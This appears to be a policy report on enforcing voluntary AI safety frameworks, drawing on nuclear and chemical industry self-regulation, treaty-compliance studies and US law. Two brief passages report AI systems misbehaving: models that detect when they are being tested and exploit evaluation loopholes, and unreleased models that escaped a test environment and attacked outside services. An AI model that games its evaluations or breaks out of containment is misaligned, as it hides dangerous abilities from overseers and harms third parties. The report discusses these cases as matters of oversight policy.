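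This pressure could be expensive for a company. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, during its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific safety problems. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more power, according to a presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank.

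INPO had support from a regulator and insurers that a company framework lacks. The NRC licenses every plant and can inspect it, fine its owner or order it to close. A plant's INPO grade also affects its premiums with the industry's collective insurer, and insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor.

INPO's members also suffer from each other's mistakes. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says they support INPO because they recognize that one utility's actions affect them all. A single accident can turn voters against nuclear power everywhere. The effects are also financial. Devanney, a blogger who thinks much more highly of INPO than of the NRC, notes that federal liability law in effect makes American plants insure one another.

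The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every utility with a nuclear plant is a member and there are no non-members to compare them with. INPO's reports are also confidential, which can leave the public uninformed about safety problems. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC did not issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

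The system now has to deal with a new kind of company. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Several others said they might join later, and one adviser said it was too early to commit fully. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to reduce its inspections, which its chair justifies partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO has worked because a regulator stood behind it, weakening the regulator now is risky.

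After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman Bill Reilly told reporters that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). American AI developers have no licensing agency like the NRC and no collective insurer that grades them. But a disaster caused by one developer could bring strict regulation on all of them.

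### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without most of this support. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. Nash observes that trade associations have written environmental codes only in industries that people distrust.

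The Chemical Manufacturers Association created its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The code listed more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets for reducing pollution and assessed its own progress, with no outside check required. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but a decade later it had not expelled anyone for doing so.

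In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports of toxic releases that factories must send to the federal government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. This kept plants from scoring badly just because they were large or because their products were unusually dirty to make.

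Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox ran a stricter test that removed permanent differences between companies, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. But this test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care produced no visible benefit among its members, but weak evidence that it made them worse.

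The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions did fall by almost half. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it. They think members did no better because a company could get the good reputation of membership without doing the work. INPO, by contrast, twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by informed outsiders.

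Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002, the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King reports in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the changes seem to have helped, and that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. This supports the idea that companies can learn to write better rules, although it took more than ten years and research that embarrassed the industry.

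### How companies kept their White House commitments

King and Lenox could measure pollution because the law required factories to report it. Researchers who study AI safety have no comparable record, so Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish about their White House commitments.

The companies had made eight promises in 2023, which they intended to follow until regulation covered the same issues:

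- to test models for dangerous abilities, with help from outside experts
- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
- to protect unreleased model weights from theft
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help people identify AI-generated images and sound
- to publish models' abilities and limits
- to study harms to society, such as discrimination
- to apply AI to major social problems

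The study's yes-or-no indicators use the wording of these promises. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on about 76% of the 480 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, which signed a year after the first companies.

Companies averaged 17% for protecting model weights, their lowest score on any of the promises. One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores match the 17% figure. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Some of those zeros reflect a poorly designed promise, because the White House asked for the same protection from companies that mostly don't develop models. That strengthens the case for letting each company write a framework that suits its business. Meta also scored zero, but it trains large models,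 so the promise's poor design doesn't excuse its score.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because most of the promises didn't require companies to publish evidence, and there are sensible reasons to keep security measures secret. High scores can be misleading too. Companies scored highest on identifying AI-generated images and sound, partly because those whose models produce neither automatically got full marks.

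The study also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. For example, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would probably have done that anyway to sell them.

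## The case that monitoring and incentives matter more than legal form

A company that describes its models' abilities to sell those models would do so without a pledge. Similarly, governments may keep treaties mainly because they sign only the ones that suit them. On this view, both treaties and voluntary pledges mostly record what the parties already meant to do. If their interests later change, their behaviour depends on whether anyone would notice a breach and how much the consequences would hurt them.

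In 2024, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither country made its policy conditional on the other's. Each already thought the policy was a good idea, and they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. So if both countries still follow the policy in ten years, that won't be evidence that joint statements restrain governments.

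MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to handle other AI risks in the same way, by sharing safety practices that each adopts for its own reasons. This could work well for dangers that both want to reduce anyway, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, but it offers much less when restraint means giving up an advantage.

### Why states break treaties

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that states usually keep their treaties for reasons that have little to do with fear of punishment. They thought a state that falls short is rarely cheating. The treaty may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or economic and social conditions may have changed in ways its government couldn't control.

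Chayes and Chayes therefore wanted governments to treat most breaches as problems to manage. The parties should talk through disputes, help states that lack capacity, and make everyone's conduct easier to see. They had little faith in sanctions, which only major powers can impose alone and work best against weak countries. Retaliation can also set off further retaliation, and a government may need the offender's support later.

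Some failed AI commitments fit this account. The White House commitments had no criteria for compliance, and Anthropic decided that no company could reach the highest level of security on its own. Fining a company for missing a security level it can't reach wouldn't make its models safer. But a company that can't yet protect a model can wait to build it, although it would lose ground to competitors. Anthropic cited both the security problem and competition when it dropped its pause commitment, so its case supports the managerial account and the prisoner's dilemma equally well.

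### Why high compliance can mislead

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and in a district that made no cuts. She hears about equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

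States choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance with little enforcement could mean that they will keep any treaty they sign, or that they sign only treaties that are easy to keep. Researchers call this the selection problem, and they can't tell which explanation is right from compliance rates alone.

The key factor is the treaty's difficulty. Downs and colleagues call this its *depth of cooperation*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so they suggest estimating it from conditions when the treaty was signed or from the earlier trend.

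They illustrate the problem with a model of two countries that each start with 100% tariffs. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each is tempted to raise its own again. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a set number of periods. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to support a 5% cut. Deeper cuts require longer suspensions because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even a threat never to cooperate again supports a cut of only about 37%. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the model shows why a weakly enforced treaty might have an excellent compliance record and achieve very little.

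Several famous treaties are shallow by this measure. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, still let their nuclear arsenals grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. World trade rules, by contrast, became stricter and better enforced at the same time. Under the old system a country that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling, but under the World Trade Organization a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it.

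The agreements at the end of the Cold War are awkward exceptions, because they made deep cuts in nuclear weapons without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without a treaty. This is plausible, but it makes their argument hard to refute, because whenever a deep treaty succeeds without enforcement, someone can say that the parties must have wanted it anyway.

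They conclude that deeper cooperation will need stronger enforcement, which supports binding agreements at least as much as it supports the view that legal form matters little. But they concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. The Seoul pledge shows why depth matters for AI too, since its best-kept promise, to publish a framework, was also one of the least demanding.

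### The test case of IMF Article VIII

Political scientists have debated Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty in enough detail to test whether signing it changes anything. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as imports. They can't formally withdraw that promise, and the IMF doesn't directly reward countries for signing or punish them for staying out.

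In 2000 Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than non-signatories in similar economic conditions. She thought signing put a government's reputation at stake, because investors would trust it less if it broke its word.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined Simmons's data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for non-signatories. But countries chose whether to sign, so the gap alone doesn't show that signing reduced restrictions. The IMF also generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over about the four years before signing.

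Researchers can adjust for economic growth or trade, but they have no data on how strongly a government believes in open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together. One predicted whether a country would sign, another whether a signatory would impose restrictions, and the last whether a non-signatory would. Each had an error term for influences missing from the data. If those influences make a country both more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions, the error terms in the signing and restriction equations will be negatively correlated, and researchers using a simpler analysis will mistake the effect of those influences for the effect of the treaty.

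For signatories the correlation was large, at −0.53. After allowing for it, von Stein found that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in its first year without them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries, because a government has to make a substantial effort to qualify, which shows investors that it is serious.

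Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Usually only governments that expect to comply will sign, but a later crisis may tempt them to break the treaty, and having signed may then hold them back. Some may also have lifted restrictions early because they were planning to sign, which would also be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this objection and pointed out that countries complied best in the year they signed and less well later, which is odd if they were trying to build a lasting reputation.

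In their reply, Simmons and Hopkins also found a serious flaw in von Stein's statistics. Her equation for signing included a marker for the years after a country had signed. Only signatories could have this marker, so it predicted signing perfectly, which prevents the method from producing reliable estimates. They also showed that selection explained little of the disagreement. When they removed the correction for selection from von Stein's model, the estimated effect of signing rose by only about four points in each of the first two years. Most of the gap came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restrictions.

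Simmons and Hopkins then matched each signatory with a similar country that hadn't signed. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. Each pair had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years, and the two groups were similar in wealth, openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to impose restrictions. The uncertainty was wide, from 4 to 43 points, and matching can't correct for unmeasured differences, which was von Stein's original worry.

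Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, re-examined the dispute with a model that allows for unmeasured influences but makes weaker assumptions about them. They concluded that both sides were partly right, because Article VIII both screens countries and constrains them. The constraint is weaker than Simmons first estimated but lasts much longer.

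So the claim that legal commitments merely record intentions is probably too strong. But conditions under Article VIII favoured compliance even without penalties, because importers and investors soon notice when a government blocks payments and can take their business elsewhere without waiting for a court. No similar group would notice and respond if an AI company broke a promise about what happens inside its data centre.

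### What 224 studies of treaties found

Article VIII is only one provision, so a broader review is useful. Steven Hoffman led a ten-year project at the Global Strategy Lab, a research centre, to collect every quantitative study of treaty effects. He writes in Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and found 224 studies among 24,096 records. It then combined the results of the 82 better ones.

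The 2022 paper *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* found that trade and finance treaties were the exception and consistently worked. In other fields, such as the environment and human rights, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under negotiators' control that looked able to make treaties more effective. Where treaties did work, they seemed to do so more through social pressure and changing norms than through slower legal processes.

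The success of trade treaties fits the view that monitoring and incentives matter most. Exporters notice when a foreign market closes to them, and they have a strong incentive to complain to their own government, which can retaliate.

The finding on enforcement is weaker than it sounds because of another form of the selection problem. Governments decide which treaties get enforcement mechanisms, and they may accept them mainly where they already expect to comply. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) is right to say only that enforcement "could" make other treaties more effective.

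The synthesis is also no more reliable than the studies it combines. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers tend to study those with good data. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that results for human rights treaties have varied with the treaty and the type of analysis, and that some governments ratify these treaties without intending to comply. An average across such different agreements is a poor guide to how an AI treaty with inspectors would perform.

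A review of treaties also cannot show whether a voluntary pledge would have done any better. One voluntary code that did badly was the World Health Organization's 2010 code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that most of the officials and other experts interviewed in four high-income countries saw no significant policy change as a direct result of the code, either after eleven months or after four years. The study attributes this to missing incentives, weak institutions and a lack of well-funded groups to campaign for the code. Making the code legally binding would not by itself have fixed any of these problems.

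### How the chance of detection changes the penalty

A penalty deters a breach only if it is larger than the gain from the breach divided by the chance of detection. In the two-developer game, a developer gains 1 by racing. If inspectors have a 0.25 chance of detecting the breach, a penalty of 4 gives an expected penalty of 0.25 × 4 = 1, which only cancels the gain, so the penalty must exceed 4.

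Detecting a breach doesn't guarantee that anyone will punish it. If half of all detected breaches go unpunished, the penalty needed to deter cheating doubles. After the First World War, the major naval powers agreed to limit their warships, but Japan secretly broke the rules many times. Downs and colleagues cite research showing that the United States missed most of these violations and that domestic politics prevented an effective response to those it knew about.

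| Chance of detecting a breach | Penalty must exceed, if punishment always follows | Penalty must exceed, if punishment follows half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 |

Governments can raise penalties only so far to make up for poor detection. A company can't lose more than it is worth, and few governments would want to bankrupt a leading AI developer. If detection is poor enough, no realistic penalty will deter a company that expects to gain a lot from a violation.

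Better detection can also deter cheating without any court. Suppose a developer starts racing as soon as it catches its rival racing, which cuts the rival's payoff from 4 to 1. If the chance of detection is *q*, cheating yields 4 − 3*q* on average. Mutual restraint yields 3, so each developer does better by keeping its word when *q* is above one third. At 0.25, cheating yields 3.25 and is still the better choice. Chayes and Chayes were therefore right that transparency can deter by itself, but it does so only if the chance of discovery is high enough and the other developer finds out before it has fallen too far behind.

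Sometimes the best way to improve detection is to change the rule. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. Few people were there to see the discharges, which ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, so tankers would no longer need to carry it in their oil tanks. The new tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but inspectors could check for them in port, and compliance was almost perfect. A port could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000.

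This example shows that monitoring matters, but also that it depends on law. Port officials had legal authority to inspect and detain ships. An AI company can refuse to let outsiders in unless a law or contract requires it to admit them. The most useful legal duty may therefore be to submit to inspection, even if the promise that the inspectors check is voluntary.

### What outsiders can verify about AI in 2026

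Chips and data centres are AI's closest equivalent to ballast tanks. A large data centre is hard to hide, and the United States can track many sales of American chips. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can train a dangerous model, run a harmless one or forecast the weather.

The tools for telling these apart are not ready. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that government and industry form a consortium to develop them. The consortium would set up facilities for testing hardware and coordinate construction of a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. IFP also recommended prize competitions, government research programmes, and ways for intelligence agencies to monitor computing without the other country's cooperation.

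Secrecy adds to the technical problem. War on the Rocks (2026), a national security publication, argues that AI's many civilian and military uses make cheating hard to detect and make states reluctant to reveal their capabilities. The dialogue the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 includes no verification. Voluntary exchanges of information are easy to stop. Russia announced in 2023 that it would no longer share data about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement meant to reduce the risk of war.

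Outsiders can also check by testing models. If a model helps testers design a weapon, they know it has that ability, but if it doesn't, they can't be sure the ability is missing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A treaty that requires a pause only after a bad test result could therefore miss the models it is meant to stop.

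Outsiders can easily confirm that a company has a safety framework, a safety team and signed reports, but these may not be good evidence that it acts safely. American law in several fields reduces companies' liability if they have effective internal compliance programmes. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* finds little evidence that internal compliance programmes reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they may be largely for show.

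Companies' internal use of their models is the hardest thing to check. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Outside victims of an attack like this can report it, but if a company skips a safety check before letting a model do company research, nobody outside may ever know.

This matters for IFP's own proposal on AI systems that automate AI research. The proposal would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and give companies that crossed them incentives to move staff and computing power to safer work. Somebody would have to see inside a company's research programme to tell whether it had crossed a threshold. IFP wants Congress to require more disclosure about automated AI research, but acknowledges that a proper assessment needs more than companies' private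 studies.

Employees are probably the best source of such information for now, and IFP also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers. Suppose ten people know about a breach, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A penalty of about 1.5 times the gain from the breach would then be enough to cancel it, compared with 10 times if only one person knew. Real colleagues don't decide independently, since they share managers and often own stock in the company. But more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a public letter in July 2026 asking the American government to prepare to control the pace of automated AI research, so some insiders are willing to speak up.

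## What can be done when a company breaks its own framework

Employees who report a breach need someone with the power to act on it. California's SB 53 gives the state's attorney general that power over large developers, and several older laws might let other people sue too. Nobody designed those laws for safety frameworks, so a plaintiff has to present the broken promise as a broken contract, a misused charity, an avoidable injury, or a false claim to customers or investors. The main claims in the United States are these:

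| Claim | Who can sue | What they must show | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The other party, or an outsider the parties meant to benefit | A contract that contains the promise, a breach and a loss | Damages, occasionally an order to perform |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who relied on a promise | A clear promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance, and a loss | Whatever the court thinks justice requires, usually money |
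| Breach of charitable trust | The attorney general, and some people with a special interest in the charity | Assets given for a charitable purpose and used for something else | Return of the assets, or orders about how the charity operates |
| Negligence | Someone the defendant injured | A duty of care, a failure to take care, and harm that resulted | Damages |
| Deception under the FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | An order, with fines for breaking it |
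| Deception under state law | The state, and in some states consumers | Similar to the FTC Act, though consumers may also have to show a loss | Penalties, refunds and orders |
| Securities fraud | Investors who bought or sold, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | An important false statement, made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show reliance and a loss | Damages for investors, penalties for the SEC |

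Suppose a developer publishes a framework in January, promising not to release any model that crosses a certain threshold until particular safeguards are ready. The framework lets the developer revise it, as do all twelve frameworks that METR compared. In June a model crosses the threshold, and the safeguards are still a year away. The developer could remove the promise on 1 July and release the model on 15 July, or it could release the model on 15 June and remove the promise on 1 July. The public faces the same danger either way, but the developer's legal position is quite different.

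### Contract

A published framework usually has no counterparty, because a contract requires an exchange and the public gives the developer nothing in return for its promise. Most of the people a dangerous model might harm have never dealt with the developer.

People who are not party to a contract can sometimes enforce it. In California today, they must show that they would benefit from the contract, that providing this benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting them sue fits the parties' aims and reasonable expectations. Factory workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua tried this kind of argument against Wal-Mart, which bought goods from their employers.

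Wal-Mart wrote a code of conduct in 1992 and put it in its supply contracts. Factories had to follow local rules on pay, hours, forced labour and child labour. Wal-Mart also stated in the code that it "will undertake affirmative measures", such as inspections, to implement and monitor the standards. The workers alleged that only 8% of audits in 2004 were unannounced, that workers were often coached on how to answer auditors, and that inspectors felt pressure to pass factories that broke the rules.

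The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, assumed all of this was true and still ruled for Wal-Mart in 2009. According to the opinion in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* on FindLaw, Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect the factories but had not accepted a duty to. The sentence about inspections came under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the contract set consequences for suppliers that broke the standards but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to check.

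The court then rejected the workers' argument that they could hold Wal-Mart to its suppliers' promises about working conditions. The suppliers had made those promises to Wal-Mart, and a beneficiary can sue only whoever made the promise. The court also rejected the workers' claim to the profits Wal-Mart had made from their mistreatment, because the company's connection with them was too remote.

These workers were in a stronger position than most people an AI model might harm, because the code meant to protect them was part of a contract. Their defeat shows that the word "will" may achieve little. A developer's statement that it "will" test its models could fail in the same way unless a contract makes testing a duty, specifies who can enforce it and sets a remedy.

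A government agency or a large business could insist on such a contract before buying access to a model. In the example, the customer could sue if the developer released the model before amending the framework. If the developer amended it first, the result would depend on whether the contract held the developer to the January version or allowed later changes. Even a customer that won might get little, because damages compensate for losses and a reckless release may not cause that customer any. To stop the release, the customer would need a court order, which courts usually grant only when money would not be an adequate remedy.

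### Reliance

People who change their plans because of a promise can sometimes enforce it without a contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The most likely plaintiffs are employees, such as anyone who joined Anthropic because of its old pause commitment.

It may not be reasonable to rely on a document whose author can change it. The closest precedent is probably Asmus v. Pacific Bell, a California case about job security. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy unless a change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992, and about 60 managers sued.

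In 2000, California's Supreme Court ruled four to three for the company. It held that an employer could end an open-ended policy even if the condition it had named never occurred. But the employer had to leave the policy in place for a reasonable time, give reasonable notice, and respect any benefits employees had already earned.

A court that applied this reasoning to the example would probably let the developer drop its promise, though two weeks' notice might be too short. If the developer released the model before announcing the change, it would have given no notice. An employee would still have to show a financial loss, such as from turning down a better-paid job. Someone who joined for the safety policy and now earns several times the average salary would struggle to show one. A court would also be unlikely to block a release to compensate one engineer.

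An employee or customer could also allege fraud if the developer never intended to keep its promise. Fraud can justify larger damages, but intent is hard to prove. A developer that promised to pause and meant it, but later changed its mind, did not commit fraud by making the promise, even if its reasons for changing its mind were bad.

### Charitable purpose and Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the good of humanity. Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business.

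Charity law suits a case like this better than contract law, because it protects the purpose of a gift even if no donor signed a detailed agreement. The usual obstacle is standing, the right to bring the case. State attorneys general generally enforce charitable trusts, and most donors can't sue merely because they dislike how a charity has used their money.

Musk's lawsuit went to a three-week trial in Oakland, California. He lost on 18 May 2026, when a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), the jury found that he knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021 and had missed a three-year deadline. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and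 November 2021 for the third.

The verdict was only advisory (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because they were filed too late (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

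The case left open the important question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, because the jurors stopped at the first question on their form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports. They also didn't decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that a company can abandon a charitable mission, or that OpenAI didn't abandon its own.

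The ruling on timing still matters for safety promises because companies often weaken them gradually. Each change may seem too small to justify a lawsuit, but the time limit for suing may start with the first one. Someone who waits to see whether a company has really abandoned its promise could be too late to sue.

In the pause example, this kind of claim is possible only if the developer holds charitable assets. The order of the release and the amendment would then matter less, because the charity's purpose comes from its founding documents and the terms of its gifts, which a company can't change by editing its safety framework. But the attorney general would have to show that the release betrayed that purpose, and the developer could reply that staying at the frontier serves humanity better than pausing.

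Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so people who would bear a model's risks but own no shares cannot. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less.

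### Negligence

An injured person can sue for negligence without showing that anyone made a promise, because negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. A safety framework can help show what reasonable care involves. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that courts and regulators often refer to voluntary standards when judging whether conduct was reasonable.

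The Wal-Mart workers also claimed negligence, arguing that Wal-Mart had undertaken to protect them and so had to monitor factories with reasonable care. The court said that the scope of such a duty depends on what the defendant undertook, and that Wal-Mart had only kept the right to cancel orders if it found violations. Its inspections were voluntary and created no duty to do more.

An AI developer would find it harder to use this defence. Wal-Mart's suppliers ran the factories where the mistreatment took place, while a developer builds and releases the model itself. If a criminal used the model to hurt someone, the developer could still argue that the criminal was responsible. This argument would be weaker if the developer had predicted that kind of crime in its framework.

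Amending the framework first would give the developer little protection. In either version of the example, the January framework and the June test results show that the developer knew about the danger and had identified safeguards against it. A jury might even think worse of a developer that removed the promise when it became relevant. The developer would do better if it could show that the threshold had been a mistake and that other safeguards worked just as well.

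However, a negligence claim is available only after somebody has been harmed. Courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which could exclude many victims of a cyberattack. And if a model caused a catastrophe, the damages could far exceed what the developer was worth. Liability for negligence therefore gives developers some reason to take care, but too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

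### Consumer deception

The FTC can act before anyone is injured. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the agency counts a claim as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

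A 2004 privacy case closely resembles the pause example. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, promised not to share customers' information without their consent. It then rented the information to marketers, and afterwards changed its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that Gateway had deceived customers by breaking the original promise, and had acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

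By the same reasoning, a developer that releases the model before amending its framework has misled anyone who bought its products in June believing that it would pause. A developer that amends first has a much better defence, because its framework is accurate when it releases the model. Earlier customers might complain that, like Gateway, it changed the terms after they had paid. But Gateway already held its customers' information, while most of the developer's customers could cancel their subscriptions.

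A company may be most vulnerable from the moment it decides to break its promise. If executives decided in May to release the model despite the promise, but left the promise on the company's website until July, they misled customers for those two months, whether the release or the amendment came first. Outsiders would probably never find out unless someone leaked the decision or an investigator demanded the company's internal documents.

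The FTC's main obstacle would be showing that the framework was material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may never have heard of the developer's framework. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company used its framework in marketing, or if business customers asked about it before buying.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting money back for consumers. But it can obtain an order, typically lasting 20 years, and seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. An order about a developer's safety claims could similarly make a voluntary policy enforceable.

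### Who can sue under state law, and Nike v. Kasky

States have their own laws against deception, and some let private citizens sue. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike in 1998 over what he said were false claims about working conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike had made the claims while defending its record in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. He did not claim to have lost anything himself, because California law then let people sue on behalf of the public.

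Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate, and that the Constitution protected it even if some of its statements were mistaken. California's Supreme Court disagreed in 2002, by four votes to three. It held that the statements were commercial speech, which gets less protection, because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. In 2003 Nike settled by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factories.

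The ruling suggests that a developer can't avoid liability just because AI safety is a political issue. A developer's statement that it has tested a model for biological risks is a factual claim about its own product, while an essay on whether governments should slow AI down is much closer to ordinary political speech. But a court may still reject a legal claim over statements about safety or working conditions. The trial judge in the Wal-Mart case threw out an allegation that the company had falsely advertised its suppliers as responsible, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Doe et al. v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc*.

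Kasky could not bring the same case today. In 2004 California voters limited private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the violation. A customer who subscribed to a model because of a safety promise might qualify, but someone who was only worried about the model would not. Private plaintiffs can get refunds and court orders, but only public officials can seek penalties, of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of a million misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Courts can impose less, but a penalty of that size would matter even to a leading developer.

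### Whether the FTC can enforce a signed pledge

A law firm's post on the 2023 White House commitments, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, argued that the FTC could enforce them because senior officials from each company had publicly affirmed them. If the companies broke them, the FTC could challenge those statements as false or misleading to consumers. The post added that states have almost identical powers. It acknowledged that the companies had agreed only to what they wanted, and that the commitments didn't seem to cover the data used to train models.

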